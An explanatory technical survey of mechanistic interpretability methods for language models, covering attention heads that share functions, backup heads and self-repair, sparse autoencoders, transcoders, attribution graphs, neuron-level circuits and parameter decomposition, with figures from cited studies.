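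When the researchers ablated query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Ablating any other query piece made no distinguishable difference. This test alone doesn't isolate previous-token attention, because piece 316 also interacts with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. That pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, also across most heads, including L1H1. The researchers therefore also removed only the contribution of 316 and 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts, and the attention to recent tokens disappeared.

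The heads' OV matrices seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, though the measured differences from chance were small. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that splitting the reading across several heads that attend to the previous position lets the layer move more information from there than one head could read.

An edge labelled "previous-token head → later head" would then describe only part of this transfer. A search could also miss the function entirely. If five heads each contribute 0.2 to a prediction and the search ignores any edge below 0.25, it drops all five, even though together they contribute 1.0.

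Some behaviours in this layer are concentrated in fewer heads. Query piece 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with key pieces that respond to "it" and "there". The resulting attention occurs mainly in L1H3, with a smaller amount in L1H5, so attributing this behaviour to L1H3 alone would be a reasonable approximation.

#### Superposition and mere spreading

Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for cases where a layer spreads computations across a smaller number of heads, so they do not call their finding superposition.

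If two heads share one function and do nothing else, a researcher can treat the pair as a single part, and the edges from that pair have a clear meaning. But if the heads share five functions, no choice of whole heads as parts will work, because the pair mixes all five functions and separating the heads splits each function between them.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) created this situation deliberately by training a model with two attention heads to reproduce the combined output of five artificial heads, each with its own sparse attention patterns and sparse OV matrix. The five functions formed a regular geometric pattern in the trained model, much like concepts do when there are more of them than dimensions. When the OV matrices were dense, there was usually no sign of superposition.

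The evidence from real models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. Each replacement had 100,000 learned units, each of which moved information using its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every unit to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. The restricted units also more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

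The researchers treated this as moderate evidence for superposition. It shows that a mix of heads is often a better description than a single head, but a function merely spread across several heads would produce the same result. Units that can combine heads in any mix are also more flexible, which could explain some of their advantage.

Functions may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues looked for learned features in layers 4 and 10, first separately and then together. The joint description needed roughly half as many active features for the same error.

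Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, suspect that superposition across heads occurs in large language models but say they have no confirmed example. To confirm one, researchers would need to know what the separate functions are. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that researchers usually don't know this for natural-language models, so a head that makes no sense on its own could be performing several functions or part of one it shares with other heads.

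### Backup components and self-repair

A component's function can also depend on whether other components are working. Suppose head P adds 2.0 to the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, head B adds nothing, and the rest of the model adds 0.5. If P's output disappears, B starts to add 1.8.

| Removed | P | B | Rest | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| P | – | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
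| B | 2.0 | – | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| P and B | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing head P lowers performance by 0.2 and removing head B has no effect, so a researcher who ablated one head at a time would rank both as unimportant. Removing both lowers performance by 2.0, ten times the sum of the separate effects.

The indirect-object circuit behaves in a similar, less extreme way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average lead of 2.57 for the correct name in GPT-2 small. Removing all three name-mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, changed this lead by only 0.28. Removing these three heads and the eight backup name movers together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

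*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. Knocking out one layer increased another layer's effect. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many individual heads in the later layers of several models, using the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The repair was incomplete, so a small loss usually remained.

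*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of which component is then responsible for the output, the one that acts in the intact model or the ones that would replace it. In the example, P produces the lead, so an account of the normal computation should include the edge from P to the output and leave out the one from B. But an account of what would have to fail for the model to lose the answer should include both edges. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that when components compensate for each other, importance isn't an inherent property of any one of them.

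#### Finding the backups

Gong and colleagues looked for backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grew. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 1.8, while an irrelevant head's stays at 0. The researchers proved that a completely inactive backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

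The researchers scored each ranking by how well it separated the eight known backups from the other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on which heads they removed. When they removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the score averaged 0.40.

Adding the heads the method selected to an incomplete version of the circuit reduced its measured incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. But someone has to name the primary components first. A different primary set can have different backups, so a single ranking doesn't cover every way the model might compensate.

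#### Whether backups wait for a failure

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components usually respond to the primary one all the time. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares only two settings. In the example, B could stay at 0 until P's output falls below 1.0, or it could always write 1.8 − 0.9P. Both rules give 0 when P writes 2.0, and 1.8 when P writes nothing. They differ when P's output is halved to 1.0:

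- If B switches on only below that point, it adds nothing and the lead is 1.5.
- If B follows the straight line, it adds 0.9 and the lead is 2.4.

The researchers ran this kind of test on four models with up to 9 billion parameters while the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed those neurons' activity in steps, from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much other neurons and weight directions helped or opposed the correct verdict.

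Of the 81 downstream parts tested, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly. Of those 68, 52 moved against the main neurons, helping the verdict more or opposing it less as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the response at two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the same roughly linear pattern, and all seven moved against the main signal.

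These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in the parts that fit. Ahmad and colleagues' broader claim, that self-repair has a single explanation, is harder to accept. They selected the 81 parts for outputs that favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and 13 of those parts and three of the ten heads did not fit. The intermediate settings also can't rule out other smooth curves, as the researchers acknowledge.

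Their account is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that measurements on the intact model miss backups. A part can have no net effect in the intact model and still respond constantly to another part, as B does under the straight-line rule. The edge from P to B then has a definite meaning, because P lowers B's output on every run. A researcher who looked only at B's effect on the model's output would not see this edge until P's output changed.

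### Stable roles and useful approximations

Despite these mismatches, many heads have roles that recur across models. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) cites Voita and colleagues, who found that some heads in a translation model attended to adjacent tokens, some followed grammatical relations and some focused on rare words. Kadem and Zheng describe heads that link a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake", or a pronoun to the noun it refers to. Bushnaq and colleagues think every language model probably has some form of previous-token attention, even if no single head contains all of it.

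A head can have a clear role and still be unimportant. According to Kadem and Zheng, the heads that attended to adjacent tokens in the translation model were among the least important when researchers ablated them, while the rare-word heads were essential. Most of the 144 heads in BERT also contributed little when removed one at a time. Because of self-repair, that result can't show whether a head is unnecessary or merely replaceable.

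*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "universal heads" that matter for many tasks. They appeared in all the Llama models in the study and in two Qwen models, typically among the last few heads of the first or second layer. Without them, a model might repeat one sentence of its reasoning on a maths problem, or answer every programming question with a function that checks for prime numbers.

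The similar positions are surprising because all heads in a layer have the same architecture, so independent training should not put similar heads in the last positions. The models may share some training history, which would make this weaker evidence that separate models develop the same roles. These roles are also very general. For example, one such head in Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the beginning-of-text marker, so we would learn little about any particular task from an edge that starts there.

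A better defence of head-level descriptions is that even a coarse one can make correct predictions. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends between places, and suspected that it picks out places that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

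The head's query and key matrices supported the description. In the residual stream, vectors for a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head converted them into queries and keys, the average fell to −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. But many of the natural passages where the head was active did not clearly fit the description, and some were not about places.

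Conversely, a head that seems to have several jobs sometimes turns out to have one broader job. Earlier work had named another head in the same model after its role in selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the head generally attends to whatever content the model is about to repeat, and that its OV matrix copies that content. Their best guess is that the head has a single role, but they were not fully convinced because they could not state the role precisely enough to test it on every example.

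A label can also be accurate for one dataset but incomplete for the model. If every prompt contains a year and no line breaks or divided words, an edge from the line-width head can carry only information about years, and a circuit that labels the edge as "year" may be correct for those prompts. Even then, the label needs checking, because when the researchers put different years into the same prompt, the head attended strongly between the two parts of the year only for 1000 to 1986.

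## Learned features as parts

One way to handle components with several functions is to keep the graph but use features as its nodes. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for something a person can describe. Researchers train a second network to find the features instead of choosing them by hand.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a vector x, such as the residual stream at one position, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary:

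f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

The entries of f are the features' activations, and the columns of W_dec are their directions. There are usually many more features than x has dimensions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term of the loss penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises feature activity, so most features are zero on any given token. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the original recipe, and later versions change the activation function or the penalty. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

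In the earlier example of three concepts in a two-dimensional space, an SAE with three features could use the concepts' directions in both its encoder and decoder matrices. When only one concept is present, ReLU sets the negative readings for the other two to zero, so only that concept's feature is active and the decoder returns the original vector.

An SAE shows what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. Suppose one SAE feature describes the residual stream before an MLP block and another describes it afterwards. Any effect the first has on the second through the block depends on thousands of neurons, whose gates depend on everything else in the stream. The strength of the connection between the two features therefore changes from text to text.

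### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes an MLP block's input and learns to reproduce the block's output. Each feature reads from the input along an encoder vector e and writes to the output along a decoder vector d. The only nonlinear step is the feature's activation function.

This makes the edges simple. If feature s has activation a_s, it adds a_s d_s to the residual stream. With the normalisation scale held fixed, it therefore adds

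a_s (d_s · e_t)

to the input of a later feature t. If d_s is (2, 1) and e_t is (1, −1), the weight is 1, so an activation of 3 adds 3 and an activation of 5 adds 5. Any effect through an MLP block in between appears as a separate path through one of that block's features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes this as splitting a circuit into a part that depends on the input (the activation) and a part that doesn't (the weight). In language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, its transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

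*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared a transcoder with an SAE on a model whose true features were known. The vectors that the transcoder's features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, while the SAE's averaged 0.465. The transcoder did clearly better, but its features still differed noticeably from the true ones.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use transcoders to trace how a model answers a single prompt. They apply the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the single token "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to put the acronym together.

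**1. Train a cross-layer transcoder.** In this variant, each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k,

where a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k. This shortens the graph when successive layers repeat a feature. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven steps of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token.

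**2. It replaces the MLP blocks.** The replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. The match rate depends heavily on the text. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), per-layer transcoders in a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from a narrow set of tasks.

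To correct the errors on one prompt, the researchers run the original model and record how far each reconstructed MLP output is from the real one. They add these differences back as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, but only because the corrections force it to. Each correction becomes an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace it further back.

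**4. Compute the edges.** The other nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, and the output logits. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value a_s w_st, where w_st sums the contributions of every route from s to t through residual connections and the OV matrices of attention heads, as in path expansion. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

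**5. Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

If "Digital" supplies 0.5 of the input to a "say D" feature, which supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, that path has an influence of 0.2. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Influence is calculated from absolute values, so two large contributions that cancel still count as influential.

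**6. Grouping similar features.** Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merged the features by hand into one "supernode".

In the finished graph, three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These feed into the "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG". Other features activate when the text is in the middle of an acronym beginning with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

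#### Checking the graph by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graph in the original model by reversing the sign of a supernode's activations. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also suppressed "say DA_", as the graph predicted. The supernode for an A in second place contained only one feature, and suppressing it had little effect on the output until they made the suppression five times as strong.

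Some of this agreement was nearly guaranteed because the experiments froze the attention patterns, so one feature's direct effect on another used the same linear weights that had produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether effects continue as predicted, for instance when changing feature A alters B, which then alters C. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the first was removed.

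Longer chains are less reliable. Applying the same perturbation to the original and corrected models produced changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes can hide the part of a computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing code in a prompt with scrambled, oddly capitalised letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. On an ordinary prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders.

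The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can explain what the model does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer. Other features switch these off when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher has to know which of millions of inactive features would otherwise have been active.

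Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error, but they can also make features too specific, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some cases because more specific features cover them. For example, a feature for American cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles. Grouping the fragments into a supernode can repair such divisions on one prompt, but different fragments may be active on the next, which makes it hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same.

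### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Freezing attention causes a more basic omission. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why heads attended to that first "Sally". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this step for induction heads in a two-layer model, so the new graphs were less informative in this respect.

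Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. If features describe the stream at both positions, the attention score of head h becomes a sum over pairs:

score_h(i, j) = Σ_s Σ_t f_s(i) f_t(j) (d_sᵀ W_QK,h d_t) + terms with biases and errors

Here s is a feature at the position the head attends from, and t is a feature at the position it attends to. The largest terms show which pairs of features attract attention.

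The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. There are too many routes between distant layers to list them all, so they trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer and can be divided among that layer's heads. But they gave up the transcoder's main advantage, because edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one group of heads moved information about "Aunt" to the following "Sally". These heads attended to "Aunt" mainly because features for a first name matched features for a title before a name. A second group attended from the later "Aunt" back to "Sally", partly because a feature at "Sally" marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the second group's keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

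The method also revealed mechanisms that the researchers hadn't expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is a particular colour, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't. When the question was about yellow, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question.

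#### Functions that span heads

The equation describes one head at a time, which is a problem if several heads share a function. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the others, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. A list of feature pairs for each head doesn't show this compensation or which heads share a function.

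One alternative is to replace the attention layers with learned units, like those of Jermyn and colleagues, that each use their own mixture of heads. Kamath and colleagues tried this, but reconstruction errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. Parameter subcomponents can also span multiple heads, but they divide the model's weights instead of its activations.

Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" because that score is high or because something lowered the others. Kamath and colleagues can inspect negative terms by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones. Other researchers look for the relevant directions without starting from a dictionary of features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language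 Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

### Whether the replacement works the same way

Two sorting algorithms can turn the same list into the same ordered list by different steps. A transcoder could likewise reproduce an MLP block's output by a different method. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how this can happen with a layer that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number can do this exactly:

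|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder normally found this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The correct solution needs three active features for this input, but the sparsity penalty is lower with only one. The transcoder learned a feature that detected the whole input and produced the whole output, although the original layer processed this input in the same way as any other.

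The difference matters when the input changes. Suppose the memorising feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. On (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.9 and no other feature becomes active, the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original gives (0.9, 1, 1). A graph built from this feature would falsely show each number affecting the other two.

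Olah replies that matching a model layer by layer leaves limited room for such differences. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. Training can also penalise differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. A Jacobian records how much each output responds to a small change in each input. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising feature. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match in real models, because superposition should blur their Jacobians.

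Cross-layer transcoders weaken the first part of this reply. They have to match every MLP output, but they can build a late output directly from early features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a small model that computes a known logical function. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps and still reproduce the model's behaviour.

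Anthropic's sparsity penalty helps explain why. An active feature's penalty is proportional to tanh(c‖d‖a), where a is its activation, c is a constant, and d is its decoder vectors for all layers joined end to end. If ca = 0.5 and the decoder vectors have length 1, the tanh term is tanh(0.5 × √2) ≈ 0.61 for one feature that writes to two layers, but totals 2 × tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.92 for two features that each write to one layer. The penalty is therefore lower for the shortcut of using one feature, even if the model really computes the second feature from the first.

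Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but misrepresents the model's steps.

### Neurons as nodes

A model's own neurons can serve as nodes without replacing any part of the model, and they leave no reconstruction error. Researchers had mostly rejected them because many are polysemantic, and Ameisen and colleagues found them clearly worse than transcoder features on interpretability and reconstruction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier circuit studies did not test neurons fairly, because some used the entries of the MLP block's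 final output, which mix many neurons, instead of the neurons' activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also ranked neurons with RelP, which computes gradients under frozen routing. On prompts such as "The parents", where the correct verb is "are" rather than "is", about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits of the same size made from SAE features were no better.

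The researchers then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

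Even so, the labels describe the neurons only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they tested edges on the verb sentences, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

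#### Transcoder features that match neurons

Transcoder features and MLP neurons are often nearly the same thing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features read from and wrote to almost the same directions as a single neuron. These "neuron features" were rare in early layers but typically accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers.

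They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they counted the features that had a close match in the second run:

| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of stable features. The layer's neurons give 20,480 candidates if each is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activations.

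The neuron features also resembled the original computation more closely than the other features did. The full transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP block's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. This suggests that many of the other features help reconstruct the block's output without computing it the way the block does. But the test covers only small changes to the input, and some transcoders with a different activation function had many stable features that matched no neuron.

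The most active neurons also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did when used in place of the MLP blocks, once the researchers had trained a linear correction to the neurons' output. Without the correction, the neurons did badly, which agrees with Anthropic's earlier result. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately.

Transcoder features were much better than neurons at representing narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. The gap may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons but use only some of them on each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals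 Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence of sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another such model.

Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when researchers looked only at their strongest activations, but less interpretable across their full range of activations. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons in layer 22 that also responded to unrelated things. Transcoder features, which combined two to four neurons each, responded more cleanly to the colour than any single neuron did. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

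## Parts made from the weights

Transcoders replace an MLP block with a new network. Parameter decomposition divides up the model's own weights instead. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Given an input x, piece c outputs (v_c · x) u_c, which is u_c scaled by how far x points along v_c. Δ is the part of the weights that the pieces leave out. The pieces are the parameter subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues used to trace previous-token attention across several heads.

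A matrix can be split into pieces in more than one way. One that doubles every two-dimensional vector splits equally well into one piece for each axis or one for each diagonal. There can also be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can match functions that overlap in superposition. The method chooses among the possible splits by assuming that a model uses only some of its weights on any one input. For example, a piece contributes nothing when x is at right angles to its v_c.

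### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four requirements, each of which rules out a different kind of bad answer:

- The pieces sum to the original weights. This rules out a replacement network that behaves like the model but has different weights.
- The model needs as few pieces as possible on any one input. This rules out arbitrary cuts, such as one piece for each column of the matrix, where almost every input would need almost every piece.
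- Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness. It rules out pieces that work only when certain others are absent.
- Each piece is simple. Otherwise someone could call the whole model one piece and stop there.

A lookup table would pass a weaker test of faithfulness. Someone could make a separate component for every training text, with weights chosen so that the component alone gives the model's output on that text. One last component, which no text needs, would equal the model's real weights minus the sum of the others. The components would then sum to the model's weights, and each text would need only one of them. But they wouldn't explain how the model works, and someone could make them without studying its internals.

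Suppose a model has a single weight of 2 and three training inputs. Its components could be 2, 2, 2 and −4. On the first input, keeping only the first component correctly doubles the input. Restoring the second component, which this input supposedly doesn't need, makes the model multiply by 4 instead. The table therefore passes a test that removes all the unneeded components together, but fails one that also tries removing only some of them.

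Simplicity is harder to enforce. Two functions that read different directions, v and w, but write the same direction u add up to u(v + w)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Some of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the reading direction or against it. They therefore added a penalty on how often the model needs each piece. Up to a constant, a piece needed on n tokens adds n log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. If two functions are each needed on seven tokens, with no overlap, a piece that combines them adds about 55, while two separate pieces add 42 in total.

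### Three versions of the method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which used attributions to estimate which components mattered on each input. Each component spanned all the model's weights, so storing one took as much memory as storing the model.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called that version impractical because it needed so much computation and was sensitive to its training settings. Their replacement divides individual matrices into rank-one pieces. A second network estimates how much the model's output depends on each piece at each token position, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so pieces with lower g can be weakened more. The training objective penalises changes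 in the output and high values of g.

Random sampling seldom finds the most damaging combination of multipliers, so adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 version, also searches for multipliers that change the output as much as possible within the same limits. The search uses one set of choices for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit random noise in a single text. This version also added the penalty on frequent use.

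### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used the adversarial version on the 67-million-parameter model whose previous-token attention they traced. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

The original model's loss was 2.71. Using all the pieces but leaving out the leftover Δ raised it to 2.72. Using only the pieces the model supposedly needed raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after only 8% to 12% of its training, so the supposedly unneeded pieces still do something useful.

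Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced all four MLP blocks with either their pieces or transcoders. For a given number of active parts, the pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts. But the comparison favoured parameter decomposition because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When the researchers matched the training objectives, the advantage disappeared. The pieces still did reasonably well on objectives they hadn't been trained on, whereas the transcoders overfitted to their own.

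The clearest difference between the decomposition and transcoders was in feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The lookup-table argument explains why the number of active pieces stayed nearly constant, since a narrow copy of a general piece would interfere whenever the test restored it on a text that didn't need it. But a constant count doesn't prove that every run found the same pieces, or that they were the right ones.

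Editing a piece gives more direct evidence of its role. The researchers found one active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked this task because it seemed to involve only a few pieces.

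### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated new values of g for this prompt, requiring only that "her" remain likely. They then drew edges between the remaining pieces. An edge's strength is the later piece's sensitivity to the earlier piece, multiplied by the earlier piece's activation and by its g. The calculation blocks effects that pass through other pieces, so each edge measures only the direct effect.

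The graph had 150 pieces. Its two strongest routes were:

1. MLP pieces in layer 0 respond to "princess". Attention in layer 3 then moves information about gender to the position of "lost", where an output piece raises "her". Removing that output piece from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The key piece involved is active on almost every token, so the model seems to be using its general habit of attending to the previous token.
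2. MLP pieces in layers 0 and 2 respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

One of the layer-0 pieces on the "princess" route is polysemantic. It responds to female names and to text about women, but also to some scientific writing.

The researchers then dropped the random and adversarial tests and looked for the smallest set of pieces that could predict "her" with all the others removed. They found just six, which matched the most important parts of the two routes almost exactly. The probability of "her" depended on how they treated the remaining pieces:

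| Pieces always kept | All others removed | Others partly removed at random | Others chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six-piece graph is easy to read and predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But it gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did, because it left out pieces that support other words. It also left out whatever normally counteracts those pieces, so an adversary could eliminate the prediction by restoring some of them. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect many circuit searches have this problem, since they usually remove everything outside the circuit at once.

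For "The prince lost", the model predicted "his" with a graph of 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the "princess" graph. The researchers again found a six-piece version. When they ran it on the "princess" prompt, it still predicted "his", which suggests the male pronoun may be the default. They did not try to explain either full graph.

### Influence and computation

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish between an attribution graph, which records how strongly each part influenced others on one input, and a computational graph, which also specifies the function that turns each part's inputs into its output. Without those functions, even a complete attribution graph would not be enough to calculate the model's output.

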